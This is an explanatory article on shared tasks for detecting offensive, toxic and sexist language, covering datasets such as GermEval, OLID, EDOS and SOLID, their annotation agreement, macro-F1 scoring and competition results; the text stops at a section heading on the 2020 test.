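# Shared Tasks on Offensive and Toxic Language: From Yes/No Labels to Toxic Spans

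## What is a shared task on offensive language?

A shared task is a public competition in which many research teams try to solve the same problem with the same data. The organisers give every team labelled examples, hold back a second set as a test, and rank the teams by a single score on that test. Researchers in natural language processing have run such competitions for decades. The best-known series is SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, which holds a new batch every year.

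In a shared task on offensive language, systems predict the labels that people gave to posts from social media or comment sections. The simplest tasks use two labels, offensive and not offensive. The practical motive is moderation, since platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) note in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* that filtering posts by hand can also leave people with symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. Their paper is the organisers' report on OffensEval 2019, an English-language task on tweets.

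### One task from start to finish

GermEval 2018, a competition on German tweets, is small enough to follow from start to finish. In *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018) describe how they ran it.

The organisers first had to find offensive tweets, which are so rare that a random sample of a few thousand would have contained too few to learn from. Searching for words like "Idiot" didn't work well either, because most of the tweets it returned contained that one offensive word and no other. The organisers instead looked for users who often posted offensive tweets, and took tweets from the timelines of about 100 people. The offensive tweets they collected were mostly about migrants and the German government, and the name "Merkel" appeared almost only in offensive tweets, so a system could have scored well by treating it as a swear word. To prevent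 this, the organisers added more tweets containing words like "Merkel" from across the political spectrum.

The three organisers, all native speakers, then labelled the 8,541 tweets themselves. To check how far they agreed, all three labelled the same 300 tweets. They discarded any that at least one of them had marked as incomprehensible or unsuitable, and reached a kappa of 0.66 on the remaining 240. Each tweet outside those 300 was labelled by only one organiser, whose label was treated as the correct answer, or gold label. In OffensEval, two paid crowd workers labelled each tweet, and a third decided the label if they disagreed.

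Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two annotators each label a random two-thirds of the posts inoffensive. They will still agree on about 56% of posts (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two annotators agree on 85% of posts, kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66. In this example, where kappa is the size of GermEval's, the annotators disagree on roughly one post in seven.

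The organisers put 5,009 tweets in the training set and 3,532 in the test set, with no user's tweets appearing in both. They found that scores would have been about 7 percentage points higher without that rule, presumably because a system could learn to recognise a habitual offender's style. Teams received both sets of tweets, but labels only for the training set. Each team could submit up to three sets of predictions.

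The time allowed varies. At TRAC, another 2018 competition, teams had about six weeks to build a system and five days to run it on the test data. According to its website calendar, OffensEval (2019) released the training data on 28 November 2018 and the first test tweets on 15 January, with predictions due two days later. A short test window leaves teams little chance to study the test posts and adjust their systems to them.

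Twenty teams submitted a total of 51 sets of predictions to GermEval. The organisers scored them, and in the two-label task the best set reached 76.77 out of 100 and the worst 49.03. After the ranking, teams write system papers, which are short articles on what they built and what failed. GermEval's winner, for instance, used older statistical methods and reported that deep learning had not improved its results, which the ranking did not show.

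### Offensive, toxic, abusive, hateful

The competitions cover different kinds of language. In the OffensEval tasks, a post is *offensive* if it contains an insult, a threat or any profanity, whether or not it has a target. A tweet whose author swears about the worst experience of their life therefore counts as offensive, even though it insults nobody. Jigsaw, a company in the same group as Google that builds tools for online discussion, uses *toxic* for language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. *Hate speech* disparages people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender.

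The terms overlap because they describe different features of a post. "Offensive" mostly describes the words and how they are used, "toxic" the likely effect on readers, and "hate speech" who is being attacked. A racial slur aimed at another commenter fits all three. A cheerful swear word is offensive under OffensEval's rule but is unlikely to drive readers away.

*Abusive* has the least settled meaning of the four terms. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) use it in *Understanding Abuse* as an umbrella term for hate speech, cyberbullying and related kinds of language. The GermEval organisers reserved it for the most serious kind of offence, in which a tweet degrades someone as a representative of a despised group or calls a person vermin. Other researchers call much of this hate speech.

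The differences carry over into the data. An earlier dataset by Waseem and a co-author labels some messages as hate speech that two other research groups would call merely derogatory or offensive. Waseem and colleagues proposed classifying abuse by whether it targets a particular person or a group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Implicit abuse includes sarcasm, such as praising someone's intelligence after they give a foolish answer. They also noticed that annotators agree well on cyberbullying (93% in one study) and less well on harassment, offensive language and hate speech, where kappa runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. They suggest this is because bullying has a victim whom the annotator can identify. That is plausible, but percentage agreement and kappa are on different scales, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

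The organisers of TRAC gave up on separating attacks on a person from attacks on a group because many comments attacked a person *as* a member of a group (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018, *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media*). The field still has no common labelling scheme. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, a paper from April 2025, attributes detectors' inconsistent results to the non-standard labels in existing datasets. A score of 0.80 for finding offensive tweets therefore does not measure the same skill as a score of 0.80 for finding toxic comments.

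### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Precision is the share of a system's flagged posts that are offensive. Recall is the share of all offensive posts that the system flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that stays low if either number is low.

The OffensEval 2019 test set has 620 inoffensive and 240 offensive tweets. Suppose a system flags 200 tweets as offensive and is right about 160 of them. For the offensive class, its precision is 160/200, or 0.80, its recall is 160/240, or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73. Of the 660 tweets it doesn't flag, 580 are inoffensive, and the same calculation gives an F1 of 0.91 for the inoffensive class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, which is 0.82 for this system.

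A system that labels every tweet inoffensive is right 620 times out of 860, or 72% of the time. But it finds none of the offensive tweets, so its F1 for that class is 0 and its macro-F1 is only 0.42.

| System | Share right | F1, inoffensive | F1, offensive | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything inoffensive | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Calls everything offensive | 0.28 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
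| Flags 200 tweets, 160 rightly (invented) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Organisers prefer macro-F1 to a simple count of right answers because a system can be right most of the time without flagging anything. At GermEval, such a system would have been right 66% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been 39.75 out of 100.

Macro-F1 counts every class equally, so a tiny class can change the result a lot. GermEval had a second, harder task with four labels. One label was for tweets that are profane but insult nobody, and only 48 of the 3,532 test tweets belonged to that class. The best macro-F1 fell to 52.71, although the share of correct answers was only about 6 points lower than in the two-label task.

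There is also more than one way to average. The GermEval organisers averaged precision and recall over the classes, then calculated F1 from those averages. Judging by their published figures, averaging the F1 scores of the classes instead, as in the example above, would have swapped the second and third teams in the two-label task.

### The competitions before OffensEval

The first notable contest was commercial. In 2012 Impermium, a Silicon Valley start-up that removed spam from websites, wanted a detector for insults in online comments. According to VentureBeat, it turned to Kaggle, which hosts prize competitions in data analysis, instead of using its own team, and paid the winner $7,000. Entrants got about 3,500 comments labelled "insult" or "not insult", and about 3,500 more a week before the deadline. Only insults to another participant in the conversation counted, so mockery of a celebrity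 did not.

Kaggle ranked the entries by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen insult a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment (random guessing scores 0.5). The winner reached 0.842. The sixth-placed entrant, a developer of the scikit-learn software library, described the contest in *Recap of my first Kaggle Competition* (2012). Most entrants used simple statistical models that counted short strings of letters, words and swear words, and the fourth-placed entrant used letter strings alone. Scores fell from about 0.91 on the public leaderboard to about 0.83 on the final test, and the developer suspected that many of the labels were wrong. The most common English swear word made some models more likely to predict "not insult". VentureBeat reported that Kaggle's chief executive attributed this to people using the word to cheer about as often as to attack.

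Kaggle's second contest in the field, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, was far bigger. Jigsaw and Google sponsored it, and it had drawn more than 4,500 teams by the time it ended in 2018, according to one entrant's blog post, *Kaggle* (2018). The data were 223,549 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Each comment could carry any combination of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment got a label if the majority of its annotators chose it, according to the documentation of TensorFlow's *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes*, a copy of the data. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) notes that Jigsaw published no official definitions of the six classes, so it is less clear what the annotators understood by the labels.

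About 90% of the comments had no label, and only 689 were threats. Kaggle scored entries by the average AUC over the six labels, which can make systems look better than they are when classes are this rare. When van Aken and colleagues trained twelve systems on the data and combined them into a thirteenth, all thirteen had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98, but the best macro-F1 was 0.79. Swearing is also a known source of bias. According to the dataset card, Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred*, a comment containing swear words is likely to be classified as toxic even when its author is joking or being self-deprecating.

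Researchers still use these comments to test new methods. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), for example, uses 1,500 comments from the contest's training set as test data. Such scores are not comparable with the contest's ranking, which was based on a different set of comments.

In TRAC 2018, part of the first Workshop on Trolling, Aggression and Cyberbullying, teams sorted Facebook comments by degree of aggression into overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive and non-aggressive. They had 15,000 comments in English and another 15,000 in Hindi to build their systems with. The best systems achieved a weighted F1 of 0.64 in both languages. Weighted F1 counts common classes for more, so these scores cannot be compared with the macro-F1 scores of GermEval. Some of the difficulty came from the data. Participants complained about wrong labels, and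 Kumar and colleagues conceded that some of the labels "looked highly implausible".

GermEval included offensive tweets with no telltale word, a counterpart to covert aggression. The best systems there missed most of these tweets, such as one asking how anybody is still supposed to take women seriously, but caught most of the offensive tweets that had such a word.

Teams in the 2018 contests used a mix of older statistical methods and neural networks trained largely on the task's own data. Google released BERT late that year, after the contests had closed. BERT is a language model that learned much about how a word's meaning depends on its neighbours by filling in missing words in a very large amount of ordinary text. To build a detector, a team adds a small output layer to BERT and continues the training on the task's few thousand labelled posts, a step known as fine-tuning. The winners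 of the main OffensEval task in 2019 reached a macro-F1 of 0.829 after only two passes over the training tweets.

### Why organisers and teams take part

For researchers, the main product of a shared task is a dataset that others will use. The GermEval organisers knew of only one public German collection on the subject, of about 500 tweets, and wanted to get research on German started. The TRAC organisers complained that people who studied trolling, bullying and hate speech were duplicating each other's work on data that nobody could reuse. Looking back in *OffensEval 2023*, Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) credit shared tasks with much of the field's benchmark data, results and systems. They organised several of the tasks themselves, but researchers kept using the Jigsaw comments long after that task ended, which supports their claim.

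Companies that run these tasks want a better product. Impermium was selling a comment filter within months of its contest. Jigsaw already offered toxicity models to websites, but the models still made errors and sites could not choose which kinds of toxicity to look for, according to Kaggle's task text (preserved in GitHub's *toxic comments classification*).

Teams take part for more mixed reasons. Academic teams get a publication, because their system papers appear in the workshop's proceedings. Kaggle offers prize money, and the scikit-learn developer admitted to wanting a new laptop. The developer had never worked with text before, and came away knowing the basics and with a list of improvements to the library. The blogger from the toxic comment contest joined three more experienced people to learn from them.

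Many teams that register for a shared task never submit results. About 800 teams registered for OffensEval 2019 and 115 submitted results; at TRAC, 130 registered and 30 submitted. Some may have found the task too hard or run out of time. Others perhaps just wanted the data, which the TRAC organisers at first e-mailed only to registered participants.

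## How did shared tasks replace a yes/no label with finer categories?

A detector that only separates offensive posts from the rest gives the same label to a stray swear word and a threat against an ethnic minority. To distinguish such cases, GermEval's second task sorted offensive tweets into profanity, insult and abuse in 2018. The most widely adopted scheme, which sorts offensive posts by their target, appeared a year later with OffensEval 2019.

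### The OLID scheme

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced both the scheme and the data for OffensEval. They called the data OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. The scheme has three levels, which the organisers later worded as questions in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), their report on the second OffensEval:

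- Level A: is the post offensive?
- Level B: if it is offensive, is it targeted? A targeted post insults or threatens someone or something.
- Level C: if it is targeted, is the target an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event?

The tweet "LMAO....YOU SUCK NFL" is offensive because it contains an insult. The insult has a target, the National Football League, so the tweet goes on to level C. There the target is labeled "other", because the league is neither a person nor a group of people with a characteristic in common. The tweet "What insanely ridiculous bullshit" stops at level B because it is profane but attacks nobody. Each tweet ends up with one of five labels.

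| Label | Example | Training tweets | Test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | "He is so generous with his offers." | 8,840 | 620 |
| Offensive, untargeted | "What insanely ridiculous bullshit." | 524 | 27 |
| Targeted, individual | "Anyone care what that dirtbag says?" | 2,407 | 100 |
| Targeted, group | "Poor sad liberals. No hope for them." | 1,074 | 78 |
| Targeted, other | "LMAO....YOU SUCK NFL" | 395 | 35 |

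Before OLID, researchers mostly studied hate speech, cyberbullying and aggression separately, each with their own data. Zampieri and colleagues pointed out that people commonly call an insult to an individual cyberbullying and an insult to a group hate speech. One dataset could then serve both fields, with bullying researchers using the tweets labelled "individual" and hate speech researchers using those labelled "group". The idea builds on Waseem and colleagues' distinction between personal and group targets.

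OLID's target labels match bullying and hate speech only roughly, though. Its "individual" can be a famous person, and a single rude tweet about a politician is hardly bullying. Its "group" can be the supporters of a party, whom most definitions of hate speech leave out. Half of the tweets came from searches for political terms such as "liberals", "conservatives", "antifa" and "MAGA", so many of the insulted groups are probably political. Yet *SOLID* (2020), the paper on a much larger successor dataset, defines the group label simply as hate speech. A hate speech detector trained on these tweets will therefore partly detect political insults.

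An attack on a person for belonging to a group is also hard to label as targeting an individual or a group. The TRAC organisers had dropped the distinction because of such cases, but OLID's annotators must choose one.

Waseem and colleagues had also wanted to separate explicit from implicit abuse, but OLID has no label for that distinction. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) argues that OLID may overlook subtler kinds of offence. By definition, level A includes insults that are "veiled or direct", but both kinds get the same label, so a score on OLID doesn't show how many veiled insults a system catches.

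### How reliable the OLID labels are

The organisers first tested nine search terms on 300 tweets, which six experts labelled. Some terms found few offensive tweets. For example, only 6% of the tweets containing "they are" were offensive. The share was highest, at 59%, among tweets that Twitter had flagged as unsafe. The organisers wanted about 30% of the dataset to be offensive, so they dropped the least productive terms and added more political ones. They kept "he is", although it had found few offensive tweets, because keeping only "she is" could have introduced a gender bias.

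Crowd workers then labelled the full dataset of 14,100 tweets at all three levels. If the first two workers disagreed at any level, a third was brought in.

The published agreement figure for level A is a kappa of 0.83, which is high, but it comes from five annotators and just 21 trial tweets. For the full dataset, Zampieri and colleagues report only that the first two workers gave the same labels at all three levels about 60% of the time. If each worker had assigned the five labels at random, in the proportions of the finished dataset, two workers would still have agreed on about 49% of the tweets, mostly by both choosing "not offensive". Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of only (0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.2. This is a rough estimate, and the third vote will have removed some of the errors, but it suggests that 0.83 is a poor guide to the dataset as a whole.

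### OffensEval 2019

Each level of the scheme was a separate contest. Of the 115 teams that submitted results, 104 entered level A, 76 level B and about 65 level C. The organisers also ran their own models for comparison. The best was a convolutional neural network (CNN), based on a 2014 design, which detects short, informative sequences of words.

| Macro-F1 | Level A: offensive? | Level B: targeted? | Level C: at whom? |
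|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.660 |
| Second place | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.628 |
| Organisers' CNN | 0.800 | 0.690 | 0.470 |
| Most common label for everything | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Teams could build a separate system for each of the three levels. For level B they received only tweets that the annotators had labelled offensive, and for level C only tweets with a target. A moderation tool has to find those tweets itself. If it misses an insult at level A, it will not go on to identify the target, so the scores for levels B and C are higher than the same systems would achieve in use.

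Only 8% of level A entries used BERT, then a few months old, but Zampieri and colleagues counted seven BERT systems among the top ten. Its advantage was still modest. The best system without BERT scored about 0.81, and the organisers' CNN would have come tenth, ahead of 95 teams. Nearly thirty teams did no better than the organisers' simplest model, which used only single words as input and scored 0.69. Many teams used newer, more complicated methods than the CNN, so careful implementation seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of method, except in the case of BERT.

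Level B went to a system built on word lists. In Han, Wu and Liu (2019), in *jhan014 at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, the three entrants describe how it calculates the offensiveness of a tweet:

1. A dictionary gives every strongly offensive word a high weight and every weakly offensive word a lower one.
2. The system finds the words that are grammatically connected to each offensive word and adds up a value for each of them. The signs @ and #, which mark users and topics on Twitter, have a value of their own.
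3. It multiplies the weight of each offensive word by that sum, and adds up the results for the whole tweet.
4. It compares the total with two thresholds learned from the training tweets. Above the upper one the tweet is offensive, and below the lower one it is not. In between, the system decides at random, with odds that depend on the total.

For level B, the team used a different dictionary and a list of words that indicate a target. They reasoned that targeted tweets contain pronouns such as "him" or "them", and often an @ or a #.

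The winning system, by Han and colleagues, recognised 211 of the 213 targeted tweets but only 11 of the 27 untargeted ones, which gives F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.55 and an average of 0.755. The organisers' CNN found more of the untargeted tweets, about 17 of the 27, but roughly two of every three tweets it called untargeted did have a target. Han and colleagues' system won because it rarely labelled a targeted tweet as untargeted. The test had so few untargeted tweets that missing one more would have cut its score to 0.735, below the second-place team's.

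Rules probably did well here because 524 untargeted tweets are not many for a neural network to learn from, while a list of pronouns needs almost no training data. Han and colleagues' own neural network reached only 0.615 on level B. Mahata, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *MIDAS at SemEval 2019 Task 6*, also used rules of thumb for level B, though they used a neural system for level A, and came eighth on level B. Han and colleagues' rules were less successful on the other levels. On level A, the word-list method missed 155 of the 240 offensive tweets, and their team finished 76th.

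BERT won level C. (In their 2023 survey, Zampieri and colleagues swap the winners of levels B and C, but Han and colleagues' own paper reports the winning score for level B.) The class "other" made level C difficult. The organisers' CNN identified none of the 35 test tweets in that class, so its F1 there was zero, compared with 0.67 for groups and 0.75 for individuals. Because of that zero, the CNN would have come 48th on level C, although it was good enough for tenth place on levels A and B. The organisers attribute the zero to the class having only 395 training examples, which had little in common because the class covers everything from football leagues to political issues.

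### EDOS: sexism in two, four and eleven classes

OLID's finest level has three classes. Four years later, a SemEval task called Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS) had eleven (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*). The organisers argued that labelling a post only as "toxic" or "sexist" leaves moderated users confused and angry and makes mistakes hard to challenge. It also hides what kinds of content a model fails on.

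Like OLID, EDOS has three levels. Level A asks whether a comment is sexist, which the organisers define as any abuse of women, implicit or explicit, based on their gender. Level B sorts sexist comments into four categories:

- threats and incitement to harm
- derogation, which covers open insults and demeaning descriptions
- animosity, which covers subtler sexism, including the kind that sounds friendly
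- prejudiced discussion, which denies discrimination or justifies it

Level C divides these into eleven narrower types. For example, the organisers label "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as sexist at level A, animosity at level B and a "backhanded gendered compliment" at level C. Since the target is always women, the classes describe what the comment does. The organisers decided against sorting by the speaker's motive, which is hard to judge from one comment, or by the effect on the reader, because the same words hurt different people differently.

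The label is thus meant to serve as the explanation. It explains fairly little, since the user learns what kind of sexism the system found but not which words led to that decision. Kirk and colleagues list marking the relevant words among the other ways to explain a detector's decisions.

The organisers took 10,000 comments from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 10,000 from Reddit forums that previous research had linked to hostility towards women. Abuse may make up less than 1% of what people post, and sexism is only part of it, so they combined six ways of finding comments likely to be sexist. Some relied on sexist keywords and some on the scores of existing detectors. One picked comments on which two detectors strongly disagreed. Of the 20,000 comments, 24% were sexist.

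The labelling was more careful than OLID's. Before starting, Kirk and colleagues tested crowd workers on 200 comments with known answers. By majority vote, the crowd correctly labelled 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others. On the 57 sexist comments in the sample, it chose the right one of four categories 28% of the time and the right one of eleven types 14% of the time. The organisers then recruited and trained 19 women, whose majority vote was right 96%, 84% and 72% of the time at levels A, B and C. Three of them labelled each comment in the dataset, and experts decided if the three were not unanimous at level A or if no two agreed at level B or C.

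Crowd workers aren't entirely to blame for this, because the task depends on long guidelines that they had little time to learn. But the problem came up again in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), for which crowd workers relabeled parts of EDOS and of a similar dataset. Their agreement was 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

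The organisers ranked 84 teams for level A, 69 for level B and 63 for level C. Again, levels B and C used only comments that the annotators had labelled sexist. The organisers withheld the test comments for these two levels until level A was over, because releasing them earlier would have given away level A answers.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Smallest class, training | 3,398 | 310 | 47 |
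| Smallest class, test | 970 | 89 | 14 |
| Trained annotators' majority right | 96% | 84% | 72% |
| Best macro-F1 | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Median team's macro-F1 | 0.832 | 0.619 | 0.423 |
| Macro-F1 of random guessing | 0.451 | 0.241 | 0.063 |

### Why scores fall as the classes get finer

Class size, human agreement and system scores all fall from left to right in the table, so the table alone does not show how much smaller classes and lower agreement each contribute to the lower scores. Scores fall partly because guessing among eleven classes is harder than guessing between two, as the last row shows. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the distance between random guessing and a perfect score the best system covered. It covered 77% for level A, 65% for level B and 53% for level C, a gentler decline than in the raw scores.

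Scarce examples are another plausible cause of the lower scores. The class "condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" has only 47 training comments, but macro-F1 gives it as much weight as the class of descriptive attacks, which has 717. The OLID results are consistent with this. Levels A and B both have two classes, but the smaller class has 4,400 training tweets at level A and 524 at level B, and the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.755.

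The organisers' own experiments with EDOS also fit this explanation, at least in part. They had collected two million unlabelled comments from Gab and Reddit, which teams could use to adapt a language model to the writing on those sites before training it on the labelled comments. With DeBERTa, this extra step made no difference at level A but raised the score at level C from 0.15 to 0.32. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the score rose by only two points at level C and fell slightly at level B. Extra text can therefore make up for missing labels, but not reliably.

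The boundaries between the classes may also be unclear even to people. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) examined the individual votes behind the test set's level C labels. Its figures, weighted by class size, show that all three annotators chose the same type for only about 18% of the 970 sexist comments and gave three different answers for about 35%. Agreement was highest on the casual use of gendered slurs, where 33% of the votes were unanimous. It was lowest on the 18 backhanded compliments, where no vote was unanimous and 15 comments got three different answers. Some of these disagreements must have been about whether the comment was sexist at all.

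Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, compared all three levels. They checked how often the label chosen by the fewest annotators for a comment matched the final label, which can happen only if the annotators were unanimous or the experts sided with a minority. The labels matched 85% of the time at level A, 45% at level B and 31% at level C. The biggest drop comes with the step from two classes to four, probably in part because level A includes thousands of harmless comments that are easy to agree on.

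Pandya and colleagues also report that the majority label matched the final one 97%, 85% and 84% of the time. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because much of the match follows from the EDOS rules, which let a majority label stand at levels B and C without calling in an expert.

Finer labels don't always increase serious disagreement. For *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), annotators graded comments on a five-point scale from no sexism upwards. Their alpha was 0.36 when any difference counted as a full disagreement, 0.60 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and 0.64 when near misses counted as partial agreement. The annotators differed mostly by a grade or so. The types in EDOS have no such order, so there is no natural way to give credit for a near miss.

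The systems made errors at some of the same boundaries. The ten best systems at level C often confused descriptive attacks on women with gender stereotypes. Both make general claims about women, but they differ in whether the claim is openly negative. The systems also confused aggressive attacks with the casual use of gendered slurs, which can have identical wording and differ only in the intention to attack. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot tell how much such errors come from the nature of the classes and how much from their unequal size.

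An experiment by Khan and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. Their combination of three models scored 0.521 at level C. Adding variations of training comments written by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, raised the score to 0.560. Including the class definition in GPT-4o's instructions raised it further to 0.602, four points above the competition's winner. The extra examples and the definition helped about equally, so both explanations seem to be partly right. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the rarest classes have fewer than 25 test comments each. On level A their best system scored 0.882, less than a point above the competition's winner, and on level B it stayed just below the 2023 record.

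The finer labels also show more clearly what the yes/no systems miss. The ten best systems at level A all got the same 162 test comments wrong, and about 100 of these were sexist comments that they had labelled as harmless. Kirk and colleagues observe that 41% of the missed comments were animosity and only 9% were threats, which they explain by threats being more explicit. But threats were also rare in the data. All ten systems missed the same 17% or so of prejudiced discussion, 12% of animosity, 10% of threats and 7% of derogation, so threats were no easier to find than the average sexist comment. This is perhaps the competition's most useful result for a platform, because a missed threat can do much more harm than a missed stereotype, yet both count equally in the score of 0.875.

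Two of the organisers reread 100 of the 162 comments and concluded that the label was wrong in 24 cases. Nine of the 24 were borderline, often because a comment criticised one woman and it was unclear whether the writer meant women in general. Wrong labels will be less common in the rest of the data, since these were the comments on which the best systems and the annotators disagreed.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that high scores on yes/no tasks hide how badly systems distinguish between kinds of abuse, and the results support them. But if the majority of three trained annotators picks the right type only 72% of the time, some answers counted as errors at level C are reasonable alternative judgments. The gap between 0.56 and a perfect score therefore overstates how badly the systems do.

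### HASOC, MAMI and GermEval 2021

Other competitions divided the problem differently. HASOC, which has run every year since 2019 at FIRE, an Indian conference on information retrieval, began with Hindi, German and English. Its organisers wrote in their first call for participants, *Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification in Indo-European Languages*, that OffensEval and GermEval 2018 had inspired them. HASOC's second level, which has the classes hate speech, offensive and profane, is closer to GermEval's. In *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), for example, a tweet insulting Jon Snow, a television character, is "offensive", while one that uses a swear word without insulting anyone is "profane".

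MAMI, a 2022 SemEval task, used memes, so systems had to interpret a picture as well as its caption. They first decided whether a meme was misogynous and then whether it involved stereotypes, shaming, objectification or violence. A meme could have several of these labels at once. EDOS allowed only one label, but Pandya and colleagues point out that a comment can easily both dehumanise women and contain a slur. They found that in such cases most annotators chose whichever label was easier to spot.

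GermEval 2021 used three separate yes/no labels for German Facebook comments instead of dividing offensive posts into subtypes. Participants predicted whether a comment was toxic, whether it engaged constructively with the discussion, and whether it made a factual claim that someone might need to check. The last two labels do not concern abuse, and could help a moderator choose which comments to promote or verify.

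### How widely researchers have reused OLID

In their 2023 survey, Zampieri and colleagues call the OLID scheme the de facto standard for research on offensive language in general. They invented the scheme, so the claim needs checking, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Other researchers labelled data in Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish using the same three questions, and OffensEval 2020 used all four datasets. In 2022, HASOC applied the scheme to 3,500 Marathi tweets. Lecturers at Imperial College London and the University of Leeds have run student competitions with the original English tweets.

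The scheme is attractive partly because its labels mean the same thing in each language, so a team can train a system on English tweets and apply it to Greek ones. The survey also suggests that the scheme drew in people who worked on different problems because its categories covered their subjects.

The finer levels have been used less than the first. The datasets for OffensEval 2020 had labels for all three levels, but the contests in the four new languages covered only level A. Much of the scheme's spread has therefore been limited to level A, a yes/no question with a definition of "offensive" broad enough to include harmless swearing.

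Some organisers still sort by target but reject that definition. A 2021 competition on Spanish-language text, at the IberLEF workshop, had separate classes for offence against a person, a group and anything else, much as OLID does, but it counted swearing that attacks nobody as not offensive. The same tweet can therefore get opposite labels at level A in two otherwise similar datasets.

*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) still uses OLID and addresses the long-standing problem of its unequal class sizes. In the training data, the largest class outnumbers the smallest by 2 to 1 at level A, 7.5 to 1 at level B and 6 to 1 at level C, so the researchers adapted their training method to each level.

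Combining OLID with data from outside the family is harder. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) used it alongside a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. That dataset's annotators recorded the kind of hostility in each post, such as "abusive", "hateful" or "fearful", often choosing several, and which group the post was about. These labels don't correspond neatly to OLID's three questions, so the researchers could only partly match the two schemes.

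## Why did the best English score rise so much between 2019 and 2020?

The winning macro-F1 for telling offensive English tweets from inoffensive ones rose from 0.829 at the first OffensEval in 2019 to 0.920 at the second in 2020, more than halving the gap to a perfect score. The organisers' report, *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, suggested that a much larger training dataset, SOLID, had helped and that its automatic labels were a viable alternative to labelling by hand, but it left a closer analysis of SOLID's contribution for later. Most of the available evidence suggests instead that the 2020 test was easier.

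### How SOLID got its labels

The tweets in OLID, the 2019 dataset, were labelled by hand, but SOLID has 9,089,140 training tweets, far too many for that. The organisers collected them by searching Twitter for the 20 most common English words, such as "the" and "of", which comes close to a random sample. They suspected that OLID's search terms had brought in explicit, easily classified offensive tweets, and they wanted subtler ones as well.

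They produced the labels by a method called democratic co-training:

1. They trained four different models on OLID. One, called PMI, scores words and word pairs by how strongly they are associated with offensive tweets. FastText is a small neural network that also looks at parts of words. The third, an LSTM, is a network that reads the words in order, and the fourth is BERT.
2. Each model estimated how likely each new tweet was to be offensive.
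3. The organisers published the average of the four estimates and their standard deviation instead of a yes/no label. Teams could choose their own cut-off and discard tweets on which the models disagreed.

Averaging different kinds of models is meant to partly cancel out their different mistakes. But three of the four models were weak, scoring between 0.66 and 0.69 on the 2019 test, while BERT scored 0.816. *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a paper by one of the competing teams, cites the phrase "a combination of innocence and corruption", which has an average estimate of 0.69, as an example of the resulting noise.

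### What the winning team used

The winners, Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), ignored these labels. In *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, they reasoned that labels from models trained on OLID could not add any information to OLID itself. They started from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that Facebook had trained for longer and on more data, and trained it further to fill in missing words in 436,123 of SOLID's tweets. They then fine-tuned it ten times on OLID, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data, and combined the ten models' predictions by voting.

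The extra training raised the average score over ten runs only slightly, from 0.919 to 0.921. A plain BERT that was fine-tuned only on OLID and never trained on SOLID reached 0.910, which would have placed it about 24th of 81. The 2019 winner, also a BERT model fine-tuned on OLID, had scored 0.829 on the older test.

*SemEval-2020 Task 12* gives the winning score as 0.9204 in one place and 0.9223 in another, and describes the winning system as an ensemble of models based on ALBERT, another successor to BERT. Wiedemann and colleagues report that they submitted the RoBERTa ensemble, which scored 0.9204. They tested the ALBERT ensembles on the 2020 data only after the competition, and one of those scored 0.9223.

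Of the 87 English teams, 58 did build SOLID into their systems, and six more tried it without benefit. The dataset's own paper, *SOLID*, tests the labels most directly, by comparing models trained with and without them. On the 2019 test, BERT scored 0.816 without the labels and 0.809 with them. On a new and larger test, it scored 0.922 without them and 0.923 with them. FastText, a much weaker model, improved from 0.662 to 0.720 on the 2019 test, perhaps because the labels passed on some of what BERT had learned. For the kind of model that led the ranking, though, the labels made almost no difference to the yes/no task.

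### How the organisers built the 2020 test

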